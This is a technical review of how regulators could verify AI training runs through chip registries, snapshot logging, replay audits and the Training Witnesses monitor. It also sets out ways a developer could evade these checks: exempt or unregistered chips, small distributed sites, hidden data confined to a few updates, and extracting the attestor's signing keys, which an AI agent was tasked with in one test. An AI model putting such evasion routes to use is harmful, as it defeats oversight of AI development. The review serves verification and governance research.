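The main defence against a developer who tampers with the hardware is physical inspection of the randomly sampled chips. To hide a run, the developer would have to tamper with every chip that took part, which is at least 314 chips in the first example. The inspectors already sample enough chips to have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of those 314. Evidence of tampering counts as detecting a violation even if the chip has no snapshot.

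This works only if inspectors can recognise tampering. Shavit recommends that companies and nonprofits practise inspections in working data centres. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) also argues that AI governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, since making it impossible is too high a standard.

### Exempted chips

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to detect whether a chip is training a neural network. He also wanted to spare schools and small research projects from having to comply. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor.

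This is a large gap. If a tenth of the 436,000 Rubin chips were exempt, they could complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 33 days at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 83 days at 40% utilisation. Shavit hopes verifiers could press developers to opt in more chips over time. He also suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot train large models together, or having every chip save occasional snapshots of its memory and code, which the verifier would sort afterwards.

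Training has since become easier to distinguish from other work, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but notes that nobody has systematically tested them on deliberately disguised training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did test disguised training. He used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a graphics processor (GPU), and fitted the monitor only to permitted work, meaning idling and running finished models. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the reference recording of supposedly permitted work, the monitor can later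 miss hidden training. For exempt chips, a verifier would need to supervise that recording.

### Chips missing from the registry

The random sample is drawn from a list, so a chip that is not on the list can never be selected. Shavit proposes an international directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip. Monitors would count chips at the factories, follow them through packaging and sale, and record each chip's identity number under its final owner. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses, and the inspections would also serve as checks on the directory.

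New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect tracking to work well for future production.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find sites with the power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and doesn't look distinctive from above.

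The risk from a hidden site also depends on the size of the forbidden run. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need 579 days for a run the size of Grok 4's, but only 12 days for one of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A hidden site near the limit of satellite detection is therefore a serious worry for a rule at the EU's level, but a minor one for a rule that covers only the largest runs.

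A list of owners also does not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. The verifier would have to sample the providers' chips and get the transcripts from their customers. Providers already keep billing records of chip-hours and hardware, which would help, but Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only that provider. Several developers might also each contribute a few chips to a joint run. Shavit proposes treating them as a single developer and sampling from the combined fleet, which is practical only for the largest runs.

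### Training spread over many small sites

Large training runs used to need one big cluster, because the chips exchange data after every update. A family of methods called DiLoCo loosens this requirement. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes over an ordinary internet connection.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to see how far a developer could get this way. He limited each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, the strictest registration threshold anyone has proposed, and the connections to 100 megabits per second. Over two years, two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would take 34 sites and $31 million, and reaching 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

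The largest of these runs, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would be wasteful. Small sites have little memory, which forces the developer to train a small model for too long, and the result would only be as good as a well-planned conventional run of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The estimates are also extrapolations, since the largest published DiLoCo run used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 200 times fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> run. The results for 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> are easier to believe, and they are enough to undermine a rule that registers only large clusters.

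Distributed training is less damaging to Shavit's scheme, which registers individual chips. His formula contains no term for location, and he states that the framework covers runs split across several data centres. Because distributed training is inefficient, it also takes more chips, which gives inspectors more chances to find one. However, it makes unregistered chips more useful, because a developer no longer has to gather them in one conspicuous building and can combine different types, including old ones that nobody tracks.

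Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
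| Short-notice inspections of suspect sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The location checks would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. If many chips stopped answering at once, that itself would be a warning. Whistleblower programmes benefit because installing and maintaining hundreds of sites takes many people, any of whom might report what they know.

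The memory limit addresses a loophole in rules that measure clusters only by speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Requiring registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would raise the cost of an illicit 10<sup>25</sup> run by roughly 50%. This would not stop a determined developer, but a larger operation is easier to find by other means. None of the six measures rates better than medium against a state.

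### What chips can do today

No AI chip is publicly known to ship with firmware that logs weight snapshots. The closest existing feature is performance counters, which on NVIDIA's H100 count operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Ansari considers these counters, which were designed for debugging, weak evidence against an adversary. He says tamper-resistant metering on the chip, a related but simpler kind of record, still needs research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Rahman adds that current chips lack the location checks he recommends, and that many could not be updated to add them.

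Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, they would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Snapshot logging might arrive sooner on chips that already accept only signed firmware, since it would need fewer hardware changes.

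## Replaying parts of a training run to check its record

Shavit's snapshots are useful only if the verifier can check whether the developer's training transcript is true. The most direct way is to replay part of the training from a saved checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the record.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a replay scheme that most later work builds on. They had two uses in mind: proving who trained a stolen model, and checking that hired computers did the training they were paid for. The developer saves the weights every *k* updates, along with the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch. The verifier picks a segment between two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, repeats the *k* updates and accepts the segment if

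*d*(*W*′<sub>t+k</sub>, *W*<sub>t+k</sub>) ≤ *δ*

Here *W*′<sub>t+k</sub> is the verifier's result, *W*<sub>t+k</sub> is the recorded checkpoint, *d* is a measure of distance and *δ* is the tolerance.

Suppose the courier firm saves its weights every two updates. The first update takes them from 2.0 and 1.0 to 2.16 and 1.22, as before. The second batch contains a delivery of 2 km with 3 stops that took 12 minutes, and one of 4 km with 1 stop that took 10 minutes. The second update brings the weights to 2.203 and 1.281, which the firm records. The regulator repeats both updates on its own machine and gets 2.2031 and 1.2809. The straight-line distance between the two results is about 0.00014, well within a tolerance of 0.01.

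Now suppose the 4 km delivery went to a hospital and took 22 minutes, but the firm lists the harmless 10-minute delivery in its place. Training on the hospital delivery produces weights of 2.443 and 1.341, but the regulator, working from the false list, still gets 2.2031 and 1.2809. The distance is about 0.25, so the regulator rejects the segment.

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repeats of the same run, but smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both on a small image classifier. When they repeated single updates, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models. When they repeated the whole run of 78,000 updates with the same data, order and starting weights, the error grew to 95.5% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to replay short segments, each from a recorded checkpoint.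 One checkpoint per epoch (a full pass through the data) was enough in their tests, and developers often save that many already.

To save computation, the verifier replays only the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch, on the theory that a fabricated record is likely to contain suspicious jumps. It also checks that the starting weights either look random in a statistical test or come with their own proof-of-learning.

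Later analyses, some by the same researchers, showed that the original scheme could accept dishonest records. It had wrongly assumed that producing a record within the tolerance would take at least as much computation as real training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, attribute the weakness to small numerical differences between machines. The tolerance must be loose enough to allow for these differences in an honest record, which lets a dishonest developer's record deviate by the same amount.

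### Proving which data went in

The adversary in proof-of-learning has someone else's finished model and wants to fake its training history with little computation. A developer hiding forbidden data is in a much stronger position, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on a false one than it used on the original run.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of convincing a verifier under these conditions as "proof-of-training-data". In a valid protocol, an honest developer passes with high probability, and one that reports a false data set almost always fails, whatever feasible computation it uses. Shavit's snapshot scheme needs a "proof-of-training-transcript", which also covers the training settings, but he defined that problem without solving it.

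A solution must show that the checkpoints came from the training described. It must also make the record unique, so that the developer cannot find a second data set that would produce the same final weights if trained on. For example, the courier's delivery of 8 km with 11 stops produced exactly the same update as two other deliveries, so a record that lists it is not unique.

Choi and colleagues do not have a protocol that provably does this. They offer a set of tests instead. One is replay with an improved measure, which divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment:

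‖*Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> − *W*<sub>i</sub>‖ / [½(‖*Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> − *W*<sub>i−1</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>i</sub> − *W*<sub>i−1</sub>‖)] < *ε*

*W*<sub>i−1</sub> and *W*<sub>i</sub> are the recorded checkpoints, *Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> is the verifier's result, and *ε* is the tolerance. The courier's honest segment scores 0.0004, and the dishonest one scores 0.55.

Replaying every segment would take too much compute, so the verifier runs lighter tests on all of them to help decide which to replay. The main test relies on memorisation. Choi and colleagues found that a language model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. They measure memorisation as the model's average error on held-out text minus its error on that piece. If the record is true, each checkpoint should show a jump in memorisation for the data listed just before it.

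They tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 updates, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and the effect was clearer in the larger ones. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when updates are smaller.

The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Skipped text should behave like held-out text, so about 10% of it should fall in the range of the lowest tenth of held-out memorisation gains. Text the model trained on should rarely fall in this range. If 4% of the declared data fall there, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of the declared data (0.04/0.10). The true figure is probably lower, because some of the text the model trained on also falls there.

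To make the record unique, the developer has to compute the random seed from hashes of the entire data set. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of a training example gives an unrelated seed, so the developer cannot choose convenient starting weights or build examples around weights it already knows.

The verifier then uses a statistical test to check whether training followed this order. It might take 100 examples from a segment and count how many show a larger jump in memorisation than the median training example. If the order is false, each has a 50% chance of exceeding the median, so a count of 70 or more would occur only about once in 25,000 tries.

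These tests detected records spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and segments where the developer had left out as little as 5% of the declared data. Secret additions were harder to detect, because a verifier cannot test memorisation of text it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% of computer code, the memorisation test did not detect the addition. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and replay confirmed the violation.

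A modest amount of hidden data added to only a few segments would be hard to detect, because the weight changes would look normal and a verifier replaying segments at random would need luck to pick the right ones. If a run has 18 segments and one contains hidden data, a verifier who replays three at random has a one in six chance of choosing it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which may involve very little data.

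The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in their leading models.

### Why honest runs drift apart

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1 when calculated from left to right. If the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, it gets −65,504 again, because representable numbers of that size are 32 apart, and the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation that produces 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.002 on an NVIDIA A100. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and every update builds on the previous one.

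Types of GPU differ in how they divide work among their parallel units and in their memory delays, so they add numbers in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type, but the same software and random seed produced different models on other types of GPU.

Their remedy is controlled rounding. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most small disagreements. This fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Rounded to three decimals, for example, 2.20349 becomes 2.203 and 2.20351 becomes 2.204. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices.

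With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights, both for an image classifier trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. The GPT-2 log took up about 18 megabytes per update, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the logged choices for each update. Because the auditor copies those choices, the trainer has a little influence over the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this influence is far too small to plant a chosen backdoor, but say the question needs more study.

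### Auditors and referees

Once honest runs match exactly, the verifier can compare hashes instead of allowing a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues use this for optimistic verification, in which a result stands unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the whole run and, if the results differ, compares hashes with the trainer at the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement. Repeatedly halving the remaining range locates the first disputed update among 18,000 in at most 15 comparisons. A judge then needs to re-run only a small part of the training to decide who is right. The scheme works as long as at least one auditor is honest, but that auditor needs enough hardware to train the model.

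*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes refereed verification, in which a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and a referee steps in if their results differ. The trainers first compare hashes of widely spaced checkpoints, then re-run the disputed stretch with closer ones until they narrow the dispute to a single update. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the run. The referee then finds the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication, and repeats only that. If at least one trainer is honest, the client gets the correct result. To make honest trainers agree, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on every chip.

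This arrangement suits a customer who hires computing power from strangers better than a regulator checking a frontier developer, because the second trainer would need the developer's secret data and a comparable cluster. Choi and colleagues note that a government that re-ran all training would have to spend as much on computation as all developers combined. A regulator would more likely replay a sample, and could use the referee's procedure if the developer disputed the result.

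Replay also exposes the data, weights and code to whoever performs it. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the training was correct without revealing anything else, but it is still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) that needed 22 minutes to prove one update of a 10-million-weight network on 16 images. With controlled rounding, a comparable update took 6 seconds to train and another 6 to audit.

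### Replay in 2026

Newer systems require the developer to commit to its record before anyone knows which parts the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash covering each epoch's checkpoints, and the verifier then selects segments using random numbers generated after the hash is published. The developer can then delete the checkpoints the verifier did not select, which saves a lot of storage.

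Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply a similar procedure to fine-tuning. They replayed 2,100 updates on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every one matched exactly, though only on the same type of chip with the same software. In another test, they planted three faults in a run of 100 updates and selected ten updates at random to audit. The audit caught a false report at update 35 and stopped there, after 145 seconds. The training itself took 363 seconds. The audit took that long because the verifier had to replay everything between the nearest earlier checkpoint and each selected update.

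Random selection is poor at finding rare violations. If a verifier checks 10 random updates out of 200, it has a 41% chance of selecting at least one faulty update when ten are faulty, but only a 5% chance when one is. To have a 90% chance of selecting a single faulty update, it would need to check 180.

Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of catching a fault by favouring updates whose reported errors or weight changes look unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had quadrupled the size of some updates. It raised audit time by 38% when the trainer had skipped updates, because the skipped updates did not stand out. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing where the faults were, so a real auditor could not rely on these savings.

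*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to tolerances so that the trainer and verifier can use different chips. It compares gradients, the raw corrections calculated before each update, because the steps that turn them into weight changes can shrink a deviation. It also checks the whole distribution of differences, since a single distance can miss a deviation confined to a few weights. It sets the tolerance in advance using honest runs on several GPUs.

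With fixed training settings, OVIG wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of honest work. None of the tested attacks succeeded, not even one by an adversary who knew the tolerance and stayed within it. OVIG's guarantee covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it depends on an honest calibration and an honest majority on the auditing committee.

Hawkeye reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplication results exactly on an ordinary processor, so checking them requires neither tolerances nor slower training. The developer does not have to change anything, and the verifier only needs to know which GPU the developer used. Badash and colleagues matched every result in their tests on three generations of NVIDIA hardware, but a full training update also includes other operations.

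The most complete demonstration is *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a language model whose developers published the data, the code, a hash for every update and a checkpoint every 100 updates. Anyone can check its initial training by re-running any step on a consumer GPU or an ordinary processor. Verde's version of RepOps worked only on single GPUs, but OPEN-1B extends exact replay to a cluster. Partly because of the extra overhead, OPEN-1B was trained on about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it does worse on benchmarks.

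| Work | Tested on | Way of handling drift | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | Tolerance on weights | 1.3% of training computation, before any replay |
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50, GPT-2 | Logged rounding | 20–40% more training time |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama with 1 billion weights, on one A100 | Fixed order of additions | 67% more training time, plus a second trainer |
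| *OPEN-1B* | Its own model | Fixed order of additions | Matrix multiplication several times slower |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights | Same chips and software | 13–50% more training time |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3 | Tolerance on gradients | 14.3% more computation, including audits |

None of these tests comes close in scale to a frontier training run, but the verifier could probably still afford the computation. Replaying 1% of a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 480 Rubin chips for a month at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,200 chips at 40% utilisation. The added training time is a bigger obstacle. A developer racing its competitors would be reluctant to accept even 13% more, so methods with tolerances are attractive despite their weaker guarantees. The verifier would also need suitable hardware, which may be impossible to buy if the developer designs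 its own chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often until the pieces between them are small enough for the verifier to replay.

### What a passed replay proves

A successful replay shows that the checked part of the record is consistent with the weights the verifier received. As Xia and colleagues point out, it does not show whether the rest of the history is correct or how much computation the developer used. A developer who trains on forbidden data and lists it in the record will also pass, so someone still has to examine the list.

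Replay also cannot show that no other run took place, so it does not establish that the coverage condition is met. If the courier firm trained a second model in secret and used that one, every segment of its record would still pass. To catch this, the regulator has to compare the recorded weights with the model in use and with evidence from the machines, such as chip-logged snapshots or the continuous record that Liu and Sharma propose. It also needs to know what the firm's other chips were doing.

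## Training Witnesses: a monitor running beside an untrusted trainer

Replay normally requires the verifier to have suitable chips and access to the developer's data. The auditing committee that Su and colleagues propose, for example, can repeat any stretch of training only because the whole task is public. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, avoids both requirements by replaying updates on the developer's own machine during training and giving the verifier a signed record of the results. The system is the closest anyone has come to a working in-environment weight monitor.

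Liu and Sharma want to make research reproducible, not to police AI companies. They note that ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 submissions this year, far more than reviewers could check by retraining the models.

### What the monitor records

Most of the monitor is ordinary software that runs alongside the training script. A small component, the attestor, holds the secret keys used to sign the record. Before training starts, the attestor signs an opening entry that contains a one-time number for the session and hashes of the starting weights, the monitor's code and the compiled program that performs each update. The monitor also measures the size of the update program, because the developer could hide a data set inside it and train on that data without declaring it.

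At every update, the monitor projects the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix *Q* that has fewer columns, then hashes the result. The columns of *Q* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In the courier firm's two-weight model, *Q* could be the single column (0.6, 0.8). After the first update the weights are 2.16 and 1.22, so the projection is 0.6 × 2.16 + 0.8 × 1.22 = 2.272. Changing either weight alone would change this number, but changing both in exact proportion, for example to 2.24 and 1.16, would not. In general, if *Q* has *l* columns, a change to a row of a weight matrix must alter at least *l* + 1 of the row's entries to leave the projection the same.

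The monitor also commits to the batch of data. It hashes the whole batch and, separately, every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). To check whether a test question was in the training data, a verifier can hash the question in the same way and search the record for those hashes. If the search finds nothing, no declared batch contained that exact text. A paraphrase would have different hashes, so the courier's regulator could search for a particular hospital delivery it already knew about, but not for hospital deliveries in general.

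After the update, the monitor records the projection of the new weights and a hash of the optimizer state (the running averages that most training methods carry from one update to the next). It then computes a random-looking number from the record so far and uses it to decide whether to replay the update. Because the result is recorded before this decision, the developer can't cheat only on the updates that will go unchecked. In most of the tests, the monitor replayed 1% of updates.

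To replay an update, the monitor restores the earlier weights and runs the update program again on the declared batch. It then compares the new projection, the full optimizer state, and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded values.

Each entry in the record contains a hash of the entry before it, so altering or removing one breaks the chain. The attestor uses each key to sign one entry, then derives the next key through a one-way function. The verifier checks the signatures, the random choices and the replay results. It also checks that each update starts from the projection where the previous one ended, and that the released checkpoint matches a projection in the record. These checks run on one core of an ordinary processor and involve no training.

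### Completeness and soundness

Liu and Sharma state two guarantees. Let *I* be the number of false updates in a record, meaning updates whose result differs from what the declared program would produce from the declared data. Completeness means that an honest developer always passes, provided that the released checkpoint comes from the recorded run:

Pr[verifier accepts | *I* = 0] = 1

Soundness limits the chance that a dishonest developer passes:

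Pr[verifier accepts | *I* ≥ *k*] ≤ *ε*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *ε* is an upper limit on the chance that a single false update escapes detection. This is a weaker guarantee than the soundness of a zero-knowledge proof, which *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) defines as rejecting false statements except with negligible probability. Training Witnesses will usually miss a single false update, and its guarantee becomes useful only as false updates accumulate.

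If replay always catches a false update and nothing else can, a monitor that replays a share *p* of updates misses each false one with probability *ε* = 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* false updates all escape is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If the monitor replays 1% of updates, 100 false updates all escape with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

| False updates | Chance that all escape, 1% replayed | Chance that all escape, 5% replayed |
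|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 459 | 1% | Less than 1 in 10 billion |

The length of the run makes no difference. The system is therefore good at catching a developer who trains on undeclared data throughout a run, but poor at enforcing a rule that a developer could break with a few updates.

The proof also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt, which means the verifier must count an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that repeated attempts would be impractical anyway, because at a 1% checking rate a cheating developer would need 100 full training runs on average to avoid being caught. The formula above gives that figure for 459 false updates, but for 100 false updates it gives an average of fewer than three runs, so the verifier does have to enforce the one-attempt rule.

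Replay alone would show that the checked updates were correct, but not that each update started from the weights the previous one produced, or that the released model came from this run. The projection establishes both, and it is quick enough to compute at every update, whereas saving a full copy of the weights each time would be very slow.

The projection is weaker against a false update designed to be invisible to it. If the optimizer state is also correct, only the single randomly chosen weight can expose the update, and the limit on its chance of escape becomes

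1 − *p* × *G*/*N*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *G* is the smallest number that such a change could touch. In the courier's model both are 2, so any replay would expose it. In a large model *G* may be a small fraction of *N*. If it were a tenth, 100 false updates would escape with a probability of up to 90%, not 37%. For a change confined to one row of one matrix, the formula guarantees almost nothing.

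This worst case may not matter much in practice. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state too, and replay compares that in full, so the simpler formula applies. Liu and Sharma also searched for harmful changes that the projection would miss. In a model with 100 million weights, they tried to alter the responses to chosen sequences while keeping the projection and the model's ordinary behaviour the same. The projection detected every altered model they plotted, and trying to hide the change left less room to alter the responses without damaging the model. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of search on one small model. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so the effect of rounding on the projection has to be tested experimentally.

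### Tests on models with up to 2 billion weights

Liu and Sharma trained GPT-style language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights on one or two GPUs. For a 2.02-billion-weight model split across two GPUs, with 1% of updates replayed, the monitor increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Most of the extra time was spent copying the optimizer state out of the GPU and writing the record. In a short test on a small model, the training loss was identical with and without the monitor.

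They then substituted, added and removed training data without declaring it. With 1% of updates replayed, the monitor detected each kind of change almost every time, at any amount that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model (give it unwanted behaviour through its training data). The detection rates closely matched the theory.

However, they spread the changes evenly over the run. Detection depends on the number of false updates, not the amount of data, so the same amount of data in fewer updates would be harder to detect. The near-certain results therefore do not guarantee that a given quantity of hidden data would be detected.

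Training Witnesses mostly compares well with earlier methods. Unlike the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, it detects added data about as well as removed data. A 2026 scheme by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, which saves the full training state and replays samples, had similar detection rates but took far longer per update. Liu and Sharma also cite a zero-knowledge system by Sun and colleagues that needs just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

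Nobody has tried the monitor on a cluster with thousands of chips. Liu and Sharma found that the monitor's overhead grew fairly predictably with model size over the range they tested, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

### Whether the attestor can keep a secret

Liu and Sharma's proofs hold even if every part of the monitor except the attestor colludes with a developer who has full user-level control. The attestor is excluded because anyone with its keys could sign a false record that the verifier would accept as genuine.

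In the practical version, the attestor is an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled to stop people who can read and run it from extracting its secrets. Liu and Sharma make the "engineering assumption" that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour, reuse its code elsewhere, or modify it without spoiling the record.

The method behind this is called white-box cryptography. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WBSLT*, reviewed the literature from 2002 to 2025 and found 11 papers with concrete designs for the most common family of white-box encryption schemes. Attackers extracted the keys from the designs in all 11 soon after publication. Shi and colleagues propose a new design that they believe resists the known attacks, but they acknowledge that no white-box encryption scheme has a formal security proof when the attacker controls the whole environment.

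Those schemes encrypt data, whereas the attestor signs it, but hiding a signing key has worked no better. In WhibOx (2024), a public contest, entrants tried to hide a signing key inside a program and others tried to extract it. Attackers recovered the keys from all 47 programs, and one team, mostly from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, made 46 successful attacks. The strongest program lasted almost five days, while a frontier training run lasts for months.

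Theoretical results are only slightly more reassuring. In *Haystack ciphers*, Charlès and Udovenko (2025) define a minimal requirement for white-box protections, which they consider plausibly feasible but "not currently clearly achieved". Cryptographers have proved that no general method can hide everything about a program except its inputs and outputs. This does not rule out protecting a particular program, such as the attestor, but nobody has proved that the attestor is secure.

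Liu and Sharma tested the attestor by giving the AI model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asking it to reverse-engineer the system and produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. After eight hours it had failed. They say that this was not a professional security audit and that they do not claim the protection is exhaustive. One AI agent's failure in eight hours is weak evidence about what a team of specialists could do in several months.

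The threat model assumes the developer has only user-level control, which does not include the operating system or the chips. A company that runs its own cluster controls both, so it has more power than the threat model allows for. Another weakness is that the monitor shares a running Python environment with the developer's code. It guards against interference with checks that Liu and Sharma describe as "best-effort".

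The assumption therefore probably does not hold against a frontier developer determined to cheat. It is more reasonable for a researcher with limited time who wants a place on a leaderboard, and it hardly matters for a developer who makes honest mistakes, such as letting test questions into the training data. The hardest case is Shavit's covert adversary, who will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Tampering with a chip tends to leave physical traces that an inspector can find, but extracting a key from a program may not leave any, so the verifier can do little to deter such a developer.

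### Replacing the attestor with a proof

The formal proofs assume that the monitor uses a cryptographically secure form of attestation, and they do not depend on obfuscation. One such form is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that runs an ordinary program and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that a zkVM logs the effect of each instruction in a table, then encodes the table as a system of equations that should hold only if every step is correct. For an addition, one equation requires the recorded result to equal the sum of the two inputs, modulo 2<sup>32</sup>. Because the verifier does not have to trust the machine that produced the proof, owning the hardware would give the developer no advantage. But a missing equation could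 let a wrong result through, so the verifier has to trust that the equations are complete.

The drawback of the zkVM version is speed. Liu and Sharma describe this version but don't time it. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a zkVM can be hundreds of thousands to millions of times slower than running the same program directly.

The amount of computation needed would depend on how much of the monitor's work takes place inside the zkVM. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) gives a sense of which parts would need the most. In its test on an investment problem, chained hashing accounted for 40% of the time when the program ran normally, but only 0.4% of the zkVM's work. The share for evaluating candidate portfolios rose from 17% to 74%, because the zkVM has no hardware for decimal arithmetic and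 must imitate it in many small steps.

Hashing and signing inside a zkVM might therefore be practical. But if the replays happen outside it, the verifier must again trust the developer's machine for their results, and replays consist almost entirely of decimal arithmetic. In a run of 100,000 updates that each last a tenth of a second, training takes less than three hours. Replaying 1% of those updates inside the zkVM, at a slowdown of 100,000, would take about 116 days. The developer could divide the work among many machines, but it would still take far more computing than the training.

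zkVMs are getting faster. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the time needed to prove a block of Ethereum transactions fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in a year. It also reports the foundation's warning that fast proofs are a liability until somebody formally verifies their soundness. Cui and colleagues estimate that their chip design, combined with existing accelerators, could make the whole process up to 963 times faster. Even that would leave a zkVM at least a hundred times slower than ordinary execution.

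Proofs built for machine learning avoid some of this overhead. Xia and colleagues cite one for LoRA fine-tuning that takes 122 to 249 seconds per update, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that proofs could reach frontier scale. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. This takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training was. But it proves nothing about how the model came to perform that way, so the courier's regulator could not use it to find out whether hospital deliveries were in the training data.

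### What a certificate covers

Liu and Sharma run a public leaderboard for certified training runs. The monitor sends each entry to the site as training proceeds, and the site checks the chain and names any known text collections it recognises in the data. This is a good solution to the reporting problem because the verifier gets the entries directly and can see when some are missing. The site also accepts records of test results but does not verify how they were scored.

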